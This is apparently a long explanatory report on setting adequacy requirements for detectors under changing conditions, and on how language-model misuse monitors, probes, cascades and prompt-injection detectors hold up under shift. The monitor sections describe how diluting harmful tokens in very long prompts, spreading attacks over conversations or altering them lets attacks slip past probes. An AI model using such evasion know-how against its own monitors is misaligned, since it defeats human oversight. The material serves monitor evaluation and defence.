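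The worst corruption is usually a plausible value rather than a wild one such as a white-out. Fauß and colleagues calculated the least favourable observations in an example and found that they look like ordinary observations from the other class. They conclude that a near-worst case is a real danger, because a defective sensor whose readings hover around a plausible value could produce one. This kind of worst case is also relevant to monitors, because an evader tries to make targets look like ordinary benign inputs.

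The result depends heavily on the size of the set the developer chooses. A set that is too small may not include the shift that occurs, while one that is too large makes the detector work poorly in ordinary conditions, which Fauß and colleagues call over-robustification. In their example with two overlapping bell curves, once more than about 28% of the observations can be corrupt, the least favourable distributions for the two classes become identical and no detector can do better than guessing. Gül adds that some types of set have no minimax test that works for every sample size, which is the most convenient kind.

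### Good enough in every condition

A developer who follows the minimax rule will always prefer a slightly better worst case, even if it means a large loss everywhere else. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the economist Herbert Simon described an alternative he called satisficing. The chooser first defines a set of satisfactory outcomes, then searches only until they find an option whose possible outcomes all lie within that set.

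Simon's example is chess, where a player looks for a move that leads to a clearly won position whatever the opponent replies, rather than for the best move. He estimated that a middle-game position has about 10²⁴ legal continuations over the next sixteen moves, and that this rule could reduce the number worth examining to fewer than 100. The rule doesn't guarantee that a satisfactory option exists, or that there is only one.

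In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon argued that people who can't compute the best choice for the real world can either find the best choice for a simplified world or a satisfactory one for a more realistic world, and that neither approach is better in general. The detector that the Neyman-Pearson lemma identifies is best for a simplified world in which the distributions are known and don't change.

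An adequacy requirement takes the other route. It consists of a lowest detection rate *d*, a highest false alarm rate *f* and a list of operating conditions. A detector is adequate if

detection rate ≥ *d* and false alarm rate ≤ *f*, in every operating condition

Fauß and colleagues give the example of a smoke detector, whose sensitivity in the laboratory is irrelevant if it has to work for years in a dusty basement or a poorly insulated attic.

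Simon's chess player satisfices because he can't calculate enough, while the buyer of a smoke detector does so because she doesn't know how much dust there will be. A requirement set for each condition helps because it doesn't depend on how often each condition occurs. If a detector finds at least 70% of targets in clear weather, in fog and in snow, it also finds at least 70% in any mixture of the three, since an average can't be lower than its lowest part. An adequate detector therefore stays adequate when only the frequencies of the listed conditions change. It can become inadequate if a condition itself changes, such as when fog is denser than anyone tested, or if a condition occurs that nobody listed.

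Precision, however, falls when targets become rarer. If staff can check only a limited number of alarms, the requirement also needs a limit on alarms per day or a stated range of target frequencies.

### Two detectors compared

Suppose a carmaker must choose between two pedestrian detectors and allows each a 2% false alarm rate. For both detectors, the scores for benign inputs and for targets follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. Detector X separates the two means by 3.0 in clear weather and by 1.8 in fog. Detector Y separates them by 2.7 in both. Since 2% of a standard normal distribution lies above 2.054, the detection rate is Φ(separation − 2.054).

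| | Clear weather | Fog | Average with fog 10% of the time | At least 70% in both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector X | 83% | 40% | 78.5% | No |
| Detector Y | 74% | 74% | 74% | Yes |

A carmaker that wants the highest average detection rate should buy X, but one that requires at least 70% in every condition can only buy Y. The averages are equal when there is fog about 20% of the time, so the detector with the higher average could vary by city or year. Y meets the 70% requirement however often there is fog.

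The comparison assumes that benign scores are the same in fog, so that one threshold gives 2% false alarms in both conditions. If fog raised X's benign scores by 0.5, the carmaker would have to raise the threshold from 2.054 to 2.554 to keep false alarms in fog within the 2% limit. In clear weather, the higher threshold would reduce the false alarm rate to 0.5% and the detection rate to 67%, below the required 70%.

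Diskin and colleagues observed this effect in simulations of a weak signal in noise. They trained two neural networks of the same design. One was trained only to classify correctly, while the other was also penalised if the distribution of its scores for benign inputs differed between noise conditions. In one experiment, the noise at neighbouring points was correlated, and the detectors were not given the strength of the correlation. With the correlation fixed at one value, the ordinary network had the better ROC curve. But when the false alarm rate had to stay at or below 1% for every degree of correlation, the penalised network detected more targets across the whole range. The ordinary network needed a threshold high enough to meet that limit in its worst condition, and this threshold was too strict for the others.

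In a second simulation, where the correlations were entirely unknown, the penalised network again had a slightly worse ROC curve but usually detected more under the strict limit. Very low false alarm rates remained hard to achieve, and Diskin and colleagues accept that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when data are limited. Their method also needs a simulator that can produce data for any condition on demand. A carmaker can't produce real fog that way, so the experiments support the principle better than they support this training method.

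### The requirement belongs to the whole system

Few detectors are used alone. Suppose two detectors monitor the same inputs, and the system raises an alarm if either one does. As in the last section's worked example, each misses 25% of targets and raises false alarms on 1% of benign inputs. If their errors are independent, the system misses 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%, of targets. It therefore meets a requirement of 90% detection, which neither detector meets alone, but its false alarm rate rises to nearly 2%.

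Suppose a shift lowers the mean target score of both detectors from 3 to 2. Each then misses 62.8% of targets, and together they miss 39%. Each detector's miss rate is two and a half times what it was, while the system's is more than six times what it was. The 39% figure assumes that the two detectors still miss targets independently. If they miss exactly the same targets, the second detector adds nothing and the system misses 62.8%.

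Multiplying the detectors' average miss rates underestimates the system's miss rate. If the shifted condition occurs 10% of the time, each detector misses 28.8% of targets on average, and the product of those averages is 8.3%. The system actually misses 9.6%, because both detectors are weak at the same time. Replacing one of them with a detector that the shift doesn't affect would reduce the system's miss rate in the shifted condition from 39% to 16%, even if the new detector is no better than the old one in ordinary conditions. The system would still fall short of 90% detection in the shifted condition.

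A system's performance also depends on how its parts are connected. In the setup that Google DeepMind tested for Gemini, the expensive second model receives only the prompts that get intermediate scores from the probe, so it can't catch an attack that the probe scored as harmless. Where staff have to confirm every alarm, the system finds only the targets that the detector flags and staff then confirm. If the detector finds 75% of targets and staff act on 80% of the correct alarms, the system finds 60%.

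It therefore makes more sense to set the requirement for the system and work backwards to its parts. For example, if the system has to find 90% of targets in fog and the second detector independently misses 25% of them there, the first detector needs to find only 60%, which might look poor on its own.

### Objections to an adequacy standard

Critics can object that a fixed requirement stops improvement. A developer whose detector finds 74% of pedestrians has met a 70% requirement and may not bother to reach 80%. Simon considered a similar objection about a man selling a house. If any price above $15,000 is satisfactory, then $16,000 and $25,000 are equally acceptable, yet any sensible seller would prefer $25,000. Simon replied that the seller may have to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next, and that extra money above a certain level may matter little.

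Neither reply works well for detectors, because a carmaker can usually test several side by side, and detecting the eightieth pedestrian matters as much as detecting the seventieth. *Herbert Simon's satisficing life* (2011) makes the related point that settling for good enough can save the effort of searching further, which is a good reason when choosing a restaurant but may not persuade when lives are at stake.

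This is a good reason not to treat the requirement as the goal. But a buyer can still choose the best of the detectors that meet it. Suppose a third detector, Z, separates the classes by 3.0 in clear weather and by 2.6 in fog, so it detects 83% and 71%. With fog 10% of the time, it averages 81.6%, more than either X or Y, and it meets the 70% requirement. A carmaker following the minimax rule would still buy Y, because Y's worst result, 74%, is higher than Z's. One that first applied the requirement and then compared averages would buy Z, which seems the better choice. Buyers can make this comparison only if they see the detection rate in each condition, so a certificate that shows only a pass would probably weaken the incentive to improve.

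Another complaint is that the level is arbitrary. Y passes if the level is set at 70% and fails if it is set at 75%, and no theorem determines the right number. People can narrow the range by asking what the rest of the system needs, as in the 60% example above, or what the current method achieves. Some judgement remains, but the list of conditions involves just as much, since someone has to decide how dense a fog the detector must handle.

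Optimising still requires such judgements, in the choice of costs. In the table of Bayes thresholds, valuing a miss at 50 false alarms instead of 100 lowers the detection rate from 77% to 69%, and few hospitals or carmakers could defend one of those values against the other. Minimax detection requires a judgement about the size of the set. Patients and drivers can at least understand and argue about a minimum detection rate, whereas a cost ratio is harder to connect with what happens to them.

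Developers can also game a requirement. The easiest way is to narrow the operating conditions, since X is adequate if fog isn't listed. Excluding difficult cases has the same effect even when the reasons are innocent, as when the four-system study excluded early sepsis cases. If the requirement applies only to the average, developers can offset poor results in fog with good ones in clear weather. X would meet a 70% requirement on the average.

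Developers can also game rankings, by tuning a detector to whatever benchmark decides the order. A developer gains from gaming a ranking however well the detector performs, but gains from gaming a requirement mainly when the detector would otherwise fail, which is when the deception does most harm. The objection therefore has force, and the remedy is for someone other than the developer to write the list of conditions and keep the test data. A later section covers how much testing it takes to show that a detector passes.

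The most serious objection is that when costs are known, a requirement either changes nothing or raises the expected cost, because the Bayes threshold already minimizes it by definition. In the carmaker's case, the increase from choosing Y is easy to calculate. Of 1,000 pedestrians, 100 appear in fog.

| Pedestrians missed, of 1,000 | Detector X | Detector Y |
|---|---|---|
| By the detector in clear weather | 155 | 233 |
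| By the detector in fog | 60 | 26 |
| By the detector in total | 215 | 259 |
| By both the detector and the driver | 38 | 25 |

Y is more consistent than X but misses 44 more pedestrians, which is a serious drawback. The last row shows that Y could still be the safer choice if the driver independently fails to see 5% of pedestrians in clear weather and 50% in fog. These figures are invented, but drivers do see less in fog. Under these assumptions, a detector's miss is ten times as likely to go uncorrected in fog as in clear weather, and the driver and detector together miss fewer people with Y than with X.

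This calculation is also an optimisation, but with a better criterion. It supports the objection in principle, since someone who knew all these figures should minimise the number of people whom both the detector and the driver miss. In practice, developers often know the detector's average but little about the driver. A requirement for each condition guards against that ignorance but doesn't remove it, and it can rule out the safer car. If the driver missed 5% of pedestrians in all weather, the car with X would miss about 11 people and the car with Y about 13, but the 70% requirement would reject X.

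A single cost is also sometimes the wrong measure, however well people know the figures. A detector's average performance can improve because it does better for one group of patients and worse for another, and the second group may not accept this as a fair trade. Diskin and colleagues relate their constant false alarm rate to standards of equal treatment in machine learning. Collins, in *Simon's Models of My Life*, quotes Simon describing satisficing as a way for an organism to survive when it has several needs that it can't measure on a common scale. For the same reason, separate limits on misses and false alarms suit a hospital that can't say how many wasted hours of nursing are worth one missed case of sepsis.

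### When to optimise

Optimising is the better aim when the inputs are stable or easy to measure, the harm from misses and false alarms can be measured in the same unit, and that harm adds up over many small decisions. A bank that screens card payments can come close to meeting these conditions. It loses money through both missed fraud and blocked purchases, learns within weeks which payments were fraudulent, and can recalculate its threshold as often as it likes. Requiring the same minimum detection rate every month could cost the bank money without protecting anyone. The case for optimising is weaker if fraudsters adapt faster than the bank learns which payments were fraudulent.

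If the operating condition is easy to measure, it may be better to adapt to it than to design for the worst case. A car that can reliably measure fog density could use one detector in fog and another in clear weather. Fauß and colleagues recommend adaptive methods where the unknown quantity can be estimated quickly and reliably, and robust methods where the environment changes too fast or the whole shape of a distribution is uncertain. They also warn against relying on a detector proved optimal only for unlimited data, since real samples are usually far smaller than the proof assumes.

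A requirement also gives no way to choose between detectors that all fail it. A hospital whose best available sepsis detector falls short in one ward still has to decide whether to switch it off there, use it with extra checks by nurses, or keep it as it is. To decide, the hospital has to compare the expected harm of each option, even if its estimates are rough.

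## How monitors of language models perform under shift

A company that runs a chat service has little control over the conditions its monitors operate in. Users ask one-line questions, paste in whole code repositories, hold long conversations and sometimes disguise what they want. Each new release of the language model also changes the input to a probe, a type of monitor that reads numbers the model computes. Tests published in 2026 suggest that current monitors do well in some of these conditions and badly in others, and that average scores often don't show the difference.

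### From tokens to an alarm

Each layer of a language model produces a list of activations for every token, often several thousand numbers long. The model has to compute these activations anyway to write its answer, so a probe that reuses them adds very little computation. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes perform about as well as a separate language model used as a monitor, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

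Their probes read the activations from one layer, halfway through the model. The simplest probe gives token *j* the score

*s*ⱼ = *w* · *x*ⱼ

where *x*ⱼ is the list of activations and *w* is an equally long list of weights learned in training. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The probe then combines the token scores into one score for the whole prompt and raises an alarm if that score passes the threshold. More elaborate probes run the activations through a small neural network first. The same method can look for deception by the model itself, although reliable labels for deception are hard to get, as the next section explains.

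A probe's performance on long prompts depends heavily on how it combines the token scores. Many probes take the average. Suppose harmful tokens score 4, ordinary tokens score −1 and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above 0. A prompt of 100 tokens, half of them harmful, averages 1.5 and raises an alarm. If a user places the same 50 harmful tokens among 900,000 tokens of code, the average is −0.9997, close to the −1 that the code would score alone, and the probe raises no alarm.

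An attention probe instead takes a weighted average and learns to give more weight to tokens that look relevant, but it can still miss harmful tokens in a long prompt. If each harmful token counts 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one, the harmful tokens make up 99.9% of the total weight in the short prompt but only 5% in the long one. The long prompt then scores −0.74, and the probe still doesn't flag it.

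Another option is to average scores within short windows of consecutive tokens and keep only the highest average. The harmful passage then scores 4 however much code surrounds it. But each additional window adds a chance of a false alarm. If one window of harmless code in a million exceeds the threshold, a 100-token prompt has about a 0.01% chance of a false alarm, while a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. The 59% figure assumes the windows are independent. Real windows overlap, so the true chance would be lower, but it would still grow with length.

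### Google DeepMind's test of cyber-misuse probes

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on 3,175 examples, none of them long, and tested them on nine sets of prompts that all differed from the training data. Four sets were harmless: short coding requests, coding requests surrounded by whole repositories, questions about computer security, and conversations about security. The other five contained requests for help with a cyberattack. Some of these requests were short, some were long and some were spread over a conversation, and two sets contained requests altered to evade detection. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

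The team chose each threshold using a weighted error that gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, misses a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions a weight of 2. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as ten extra points of misses. The team chose these weights because attacks are very rare and it considered occasionally flagging a security question acceptable.

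The table shows seven of the sixteen monitors. The last column applies the same weights to the test results.

| Monitor | False alarms, long harmless prompts | Misses, short attacks | Misses, long attacks | Misses, attacks over a conversation | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.5% |
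| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 2.4% |
| Maximum over ten-token windows | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.6% |
| Maximum over single tokens | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 21.9% |
| Probe found by automated search | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.0% |

The attention probe missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. A developer could not have foreseen this from its results on short prompts. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the probe raised no alarms on the long harmless prompts, although they at one point describe its problem on long inputs as too many alarms. A probe that took the maximum over ten-token windows missed only 3% of long attacks, even though it had also trained only on short prompts.

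Training the attention probe on long prompts cut the miss rate further, to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations for up to a million tokens per prompt don't fit in the training hardware's memory. Only 436 long attacks remained after the team removed those that overlapped with the training data, so the improvement from 3% to 1.3% was small, about seven prompts at most.

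No monitor was best on every test set. The probe that took the maximum over single tokens caught every long attack and nearly all the attacks spread over a conversation, but it flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many conversational attacks as the window probe, but it flagged 14% of the short security questions, while the window probe flagged 7%. Using a language model as the monitor doesn't guarantee good results on long inputs, since the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55% of the long attacks.

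Evasion was still the monitors' main weakness. On the harder of the two sets of altered attacks, the window probe missed 42% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. The single-token probe missed only 4%, but it flagged almost half of all long coding requests, which is too many for most services.

A monitor can have a low weighted error and still miss most attacks of one type. The attention probe's weighted error was 3.5%, but it missed seven of every eight long attacks. The ranking also depends on the weights. Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the resulting miss rates were extremely high, and they report both versions. Under the first, the attention probe had a weighted error of 0.94% and missed 92% of long attacks, yet it ranked ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had a weighted error of 1.32% and missed 6%. A separate limit on misses for each type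 of prompt would have ruled out the attention probe under either set of weights.

Some of the differences between the better probes are probably noise. The team trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. When they simulated repeating this procedure, the window probe beat the probe found by automated search 51% of the time. Some test sets were also small. The false alarm rates on harmless conversations all differ by multiples of 1.64 percentage points, which implies that the set had only about 61 conversations.

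The automated search used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and the best-scoring versions are kept. It tried about 2,500 designs and selected among them using data that included some long prompts. Although the resulting probe's parameters were fitted to short prompts, its low miss rate on long attacks is therefore weaker evidence of generalisation than the window probe's.

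In the same study, the plain attention probe was among the best designs on public datasets where training and test data came from the same source, and it slightly outperformed the window probe. A developer who expected only short prompts like those in training would have good reason to prefer the attention probe.

### Passing uncertain prompts to a larger model

The two-threshold monitor from the first section, which sends prompts with intermediate scores to a language model, is called a cascade. Its main purpose here is to save money. A later section covers wider uses of handing over uncertain cases.

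To find the two thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start by sending every prompt to the language model. They then move prompts to the probe from both ends of the score range, beginning wherever this adds the least error for each call saved. The error can fall at first, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong. They continue until the probe handles every prompt, which gives the lowest error this method can reach for each number of language model calls. A developer can then choose among those settings.

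Their best cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. They report that it cost roughly a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt. An appendix gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as about 3%, so the exact saving is uncertain, but it is large in either case.

The improvement in accuracy is much less certain. The 95% intervals of most cascade settings overlap, and Kramár and colleagues warn against reading much into their ranking. A probe's interval measures how much the result would change with another 100 training runs, while the language model's interval measures the effect of having a limited number of test prompts. Neither covers both sources of error, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The team also used test results to find the best setting, which they consider harmless because they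 varied only one quantity.

A shift can weaken a cascade without affecting the language model. Take the detector from the earlier worked example, with benign scores averaging 0 and target scores averaging 3, and suppose it sends every input that scores between 1.5 and 3 to the language model. About 7% of targets score below 1.5, so the language model never receives them. If the average target score falls to 2, that share rises to 31%, and the system misses at least that many targets even if the language model makes no errors. If benign scores rise by 0.5 instead, the share of benign inputs sent to the language model grows from 6.5% to 15%, which more than doubles the cost of running it.

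### Detectors of prompt injection

Prompt injection is text meant to override the instructions a developer has given a language model. It may come from the user or from a web page or document that the model reads. Shire and Kim (2026) tested seven detectors in *PIDS-Bench*, all of which read text rather than activations. They trained three: a simple classifier based on word frequencies, and two small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. The other four were published models, used unchanged.

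The three trained detectors had F1 scores of 0.966, 0.983 and 0.988 on held-out data. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, so it is high only if both are high. Shire and Kim then tested the first two detectors on medical, legal, financial and programming text, with 250 harmless prompts and 250 injections in each field.

DistilBERT detected only 44% of injections in programming text, compared with at least 99% in each of the other three fields. The word-frequency classifier detected 92% in programming text, but it flagged 25% of harmless legal text. DistilBERT's false alarm rate on legal text also averaged 25%, though it varied so much between training runs that the average is only a rough guide. DistilBERT's F1 score over all four fields was 0.889, which does not show how many injections it missed in programming text or how much harmless legal text it flagged.

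The detectors did worse on harmless text about security. Shire and Kim collected 872 prompts from public datasets that mention topics such as security, system prompts or instructions but contain no attack. With the threshold at 0.5, DeBERTa flagged 31% of them and the other two trained detectors 46% each. Shire and Kim then tried every threshold, but none of the three detectors had one that kept F1 at 0.95 or more and false alarms on these prompts at 10% or less. The lowest false alarm rates at that F1 averaged between 23% and 28%.

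Moving the threshold can't solve this, because the detectors are confident when they are wrong. In one DeBERTa run on a larger set of harmless prompts, including 600 written for the benchmark, 32% of the prompts scored above 0.9 and only about 5% scored between 0.1 and 0.9. Validation data also gave little guidance on where to set the threshold. Across five DeBERTa training runs, the threshold with the best validation F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, because F1 barely changed between those values.

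Shire and Kim suspect that the detectors rely on words and formats that are common in attacks, though they didn't test this directly. The idea gets some support from the results of a fixed list of keywords and patterns, which caught only 3.5% of the injections in the held-out data but flagged 23% of the larger harmless set. When Shire and Kim added harmless examples that resemble attacks to the training data, false alarms nearly disappeared on the prompts written for the benchmark, but most remained on prompts from public datasets. A developer who tested the improved detector only on prompts in the same style as the new training examples would wrongly conclude that the false alarms had been fixed.

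These rates describe prompts selected to be difficult, not ordinary traffic, but even a small share of such prompts can matter. If 1% of a service's inputs resembled them and DeBERTa flagged 31% of those, the overall false alarm rate would rise by about 0.3 percentage points. If 1 in 1,000 inputs were an attack, these prompts alone would cause about three false alarms for every attack.

Two of the published models, PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3, are designed to detect a wider range of unsafe content. They flagged less of the larger harmless set (15% and 18%, respectively) but missed many more injections, detecting only 37% and 42% of those in the held-out data.

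### Moving a probe to new data

Fomin's test, described in the first section, showed that a misuse probe can lose much of its accuracy on a dataset absent from training. Research on other uses of probes gives mixed results. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) asked two language models whether programs were correct, then tried to predict when those verdicts could be trusted, using the models' confidence, probes on their activations and several other signals. They transferred some predictors between two benchmarks, one of algorithm puzzles and the other of practical tasks that use software libraries, and others between Python, C++ and Java.

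No predictor of the models' verdicts transferred reliably between the benchmarks. The best result across programming languages came from a probe that reads only the part of the activations that controls the model's verdict. On Qwen3-Coder, its AUC exceeded that of the model's own confidence by 0.11 without a shift and by 0.09 after a change of language. On the other model, gpt-oss-20b, no method was clearly better than the others, so an improvement measured on one model is not a safe basis for choosing a monitor for another.

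Campos and colleagues also tried to predict whether the programs themselves were correct. These predictors transferred better between benchmarks, but largely because they detected problems on which the model tends to fail. They were much worse at telling correct from incorrect solutions to the same problem. A misuse probe could have a similar weakness if it learned to detect risky topics but couldn't separate harmful from harmless requests within a topic. Shire and Kim saw roughly this weakness in text classifiers.

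Some probes still work after the data changes, even without retraining. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave models a list of names paired with words, followed by distracting text, and asked which word was paired with a given name. They treated disagreement between the model's answer and the answer a probe read from its activations as a sign of error. On six models, this detected errors better than the model's own confidence, by an average of 0.100 AUC, after a change in the vocabulary, the distracting text or its amount. When two of these changed together, the advantage held on five of the six models. The task is artificial and each answer is a single token, so the result is only weak evidence about misuse monitors.

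### Moving a probe to an updated or different model

Updating a model can make its existing monitors less accurate, and how often this happens depends on the kind of update. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* tested four kinds of monitor on two open models and counted how often AUC fell by 0.05 or more. It fell by that much in only 1% to 3% of tests after quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, and in 43% to 54% of tests after fine-tuning. In about 14% of the fine-tuning tests, AUC fell below 0.70.

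The rate of large drops also varied by monitor. Across all updates, it was 57% of tests for the probe for personal information and 8% for a probe that separates unsafe requests from safe ones that only look unsafe. The 2,520 tests cover only 84 combinations of model, monitor and update, each repeated with six layers and five training samples, so these percentages are less precise than they would be with 2,520 independent tests.

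Small drops in AUC again came with large drops in detection. For the probe that detects harmful requests, the median loss was 0.024 in AUC but 10 percentage points in detection at a 1% false alarm rate. For a probe that detects high-stakes situations, the losses were 0.014 and 12 points. A developer who checks only AUC after an update could easily miss the drop in detection. The drop seems repairable, since realigning the activations fixed all 111 stale probes it was tried on.

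An entirely different model is a bigger change, because its activations share no meaning with the old model's. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports that ordinary probes performed no better than chance when moved between two models whose activations have the same number of dimensions. Bakker and Louizos then described each input by how similar its activations are to those of several hundred reference examples. Both models process the same reference examples, so a probe trained on these similarities in one model can run on the other without new labels.

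For safety monitoring, the transferred probes kept 85% of the original probes' AUC above chance, on average over two datasets. The AUC fell from 0.949 to 0.864 on one dataset and from 0.875 to 0.836 on the other. Those results come from models in the group used to choose the best probe. On three models outside that group, the AUC for the first dataset was 0.792, 0.630 and 0.575. These estimates are imprecise because at most 4.8% of the newer models' answers were unsafe, but the last two are low enough to concern anyone planning to rely on a transferred monitor. Bakker and Louizos also found that losses in safety monitoring looked larger when they measured detection at a 10% false alarm rate instead of AUC.

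A probe trained on one model can fail on another even when the second model contains the information the probe needs. When probes were used to predict whether a model's solution to a maths problem would be correct, those trained on other models had an AUC of about 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, while one trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached about 0.79. Changing both the data and the model can also lower performance more than changing the model alone. On the second safety dataset, a probe from another model had an AUC of 0.836 when trained on that dataset and 0.651 when trained on the first one.

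### Changing the numerical settings

A server's settings can slightly change the activations for the same prompt. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions affects the last digits, and that order can depend on how many prompts the server processes at once (the batch size). Storing numbers with fewer digits makes the rounding coarser.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* trained probes on three language models at one batch size and precision, then ran them at others. At the prompt, very few verdicts changed, and accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points. At the highest precision, changing only the batch size changed no verdicts. The probes classified film reviews and text messages rather than misuse, so a misuse probe with many scores close to its threshold could be less stable.

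A monitor's accuracy can change little even when many of its verdicts change, because some changes correct errors and others create new ones. The share of verdicts that changed was two to nine times the share implied by the changes in accuracy. A developer who wants to know whether a new server setting affects a monitor should therefore compare its individual verdicts under the old and new settings.

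The results were less stable for probes that read the model's answer as the model generates it. A tiny rounding difference can change which token the model picks, and every later token then follows from a different text. In one common low-precision format, changing only the batch size changed the twentieth token in 25% of answers. Where the two runs had produced different tokens, 12.9% of the probe's verdicts changed, compared with at most 0.15% where the tokens were the same. A company that tests a monitor under one server setting and runs it under another can therefore expect nearly the same verdicts on prompts, but not on answers.

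## Testing whether a detector is adequate

A test of whether a detector meets its requirement can only estimate the detection and false alarm rates, because it uses a limited number of inputs. A detector that catches 28 of 30 targets (93%), for example, could easily have a true detection rate of 85%. The developer and the buyer therefore have to agree before the test on how many inputs to use, how many mistakes to allow and which conditions to include.

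### How many inputs a test needs

Suppose the requirement is a detection rate of at least 90%. A detector with a true rate of exactly 90% catches *n* independent targets in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ. The tester wants such a detector to pass by luck no more than 5% of the time, so *n* has to satisfy

0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05

If detections are independent, a detector with a true detection rate of 90% has a 5.2% chance of catching all of 28 targets and a 4.7% chance of catching all of 29. A detector that catches all 29 has therefore shown a detection rate of at least 90% at 95% confidence.

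If the tester allows one miss, a 90% detector has more ways to pass, and its chance of passing is

0.9ⁿ + *n* × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

This first falls below 5% at 46 targets. The table continues the calculation and adds the chance that a better detector passes.

| Misses allowed | Targets needed | Chance that a 95% detector passes | Chance that a 99% detector passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% | 75% |
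| 1 | 46 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% | 98% |
| 5 | 103 | 59% | 99.9% |

The 29-target test uses the fewest targets, but a quarter of detectors that catch 99% of targets fail it, as do three quarters of those that catch 95%. Failing a small test is therefore weak evidence that a detector is inadequate.

The same reasoning applies to false alarms, but the test needs more inputs because the permitted rates are lower. To show a false alarm rate of at most 0.1%, the tester needs 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which takes 2,995 benign inputs with no false alarms. If one false alarm is allowed, it takes about 4,740. The number of inputs needed for an error-free test is roughly 3 divided by the permitted rate. Google DeepMind's test of cyber-misuse probes included only about 61 harmless conversations, so even a probe that flagged none of them could have had a false alarm rate of almost 5%.

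The test rejects an inadequate detector at least 95% of the time, but that doesn't mean 95% of the detectors that pass are adequate. Suppose developers submit 100 detectors, of which 10 catch 99% of targets and 90 catch slightly less than 90%. About seven of the good detectors and four of the others would pass the 29-target test, so more than a third of the detectors that passed would be inadequate. A detector's precision falls for the same reason when targets are rare.

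The tester also has to fix the plan in advance. If the tester adds 17 targets, for a total of 46, whenever the detector misses exactly one of the first 29, a 90% detector's chance of passing rises from under 5% to 7%. If a developer can repeat the 29-target test on new data, a 90% detector has a 21% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

Finally, the targets have to be independent. Twenty-nine video frames of one pedestrian are closer to one independent target than to 29, and the same is true of 29 rewordings of one attack prompt.

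### The 90/95 rule in aircraft inspection

Engineers who inspect aircraft parts for cracks have long used a standard of 90% detection at 95% confidence, written 90/95. NASA sets standard flaw sizes for common methods of inspecting fracture-critical hardware, meaning parts whose breakage could be catastrophic. It chooses each size so that most trained and certified inspectors should achieve at least 90/95 for flaws of that size.

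The main guide to these tests is MIL-HDBK-1823A, the Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009). It is only guidance, and a contractor doesn't have to comply even if a contract cites it as a requirement. According to Statistical Engineering's *mh1823 Algorithms*, the handbook explains how to make test specimens, fit a curve of detection probability against flaw size, put 95% confidence bounds around the curve and weigh detection against false calls. An industry standard, *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* (2023), covers inspections whose only result is whether a flaw was found.

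Engineers use the flaw size at which the lower confidence bound on the probability of detection reaches 90%. An inspector may find much smaller cracks, but engineers can't count on it. They can design the part to survive with a crack of the larger size until the next inspection, so the detection requirement follows from what the whole system needs.

Detecting 29 out of 29 flaws of one size demonstrates the 90/95 level for that size. Fitting a curve to the results at every size can require fewer specimens per size, but it relies on detection changing smoothly with size. Testers of a pedestrian detector could fit a similar curve for fog density or distance. This would be harder for a misuse monitor, because no single quantity measures how difficult an attack prompt is to recognise.

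### Testing each condition separately

Suppose a pedestrian detector has to work in four kinds of weather and three levels of light, which makes 12 conditions. If it has to pass separately in each condition, the 29-target test needs 348 targets, and the test for a 0.1% false alarm rate needs about 36,000 benign inputs. Inputs for some conditions, such as snow at dusk, will be hard to find.

Testing in more conditions also makes it harder for a good detector to pass. A detector that catches 99% of targets in every condition passes one 29-target test 75% of the time, but it passes all 12 only 3% of the time. With 103 targets and five permitted misses in each condition, it passes all 12 about 99% of the time, but the total rises to 1,236 targets.

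Running 12 tests doesn't require a stricter confidence level for each one, as long as the detector must pass them all. A detector that falls short in fog can pass overall only if it passes the fog test, which happens at most 5% of the time. This no longer holds if the developer can drop the conditions the detector fails and advertise the rest.

Pooling all the conditions into one test requires much less data than testing each one separately, but it can hide a failure. Suppose a tester collects 300 targets, 285 in clear weather and 15 in fog. A detector that found every target in clear weather but missed every target in fog would still have a detection rate of 95%.

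| | Targets | Detected | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 285 | 279 | 98% |
| Fog | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| Pooled | 300 | 287 | 96% |

The pooled result easily passes the 90/95 test, since a detector with a true rate of 90% would do this well less than once in 1,000 tests. But the detector misses almost half the pedestrians in fog. Testing it on more data in the same proportions would make the pooled result more convincing without improving detection in fog.

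### What a passed test covers

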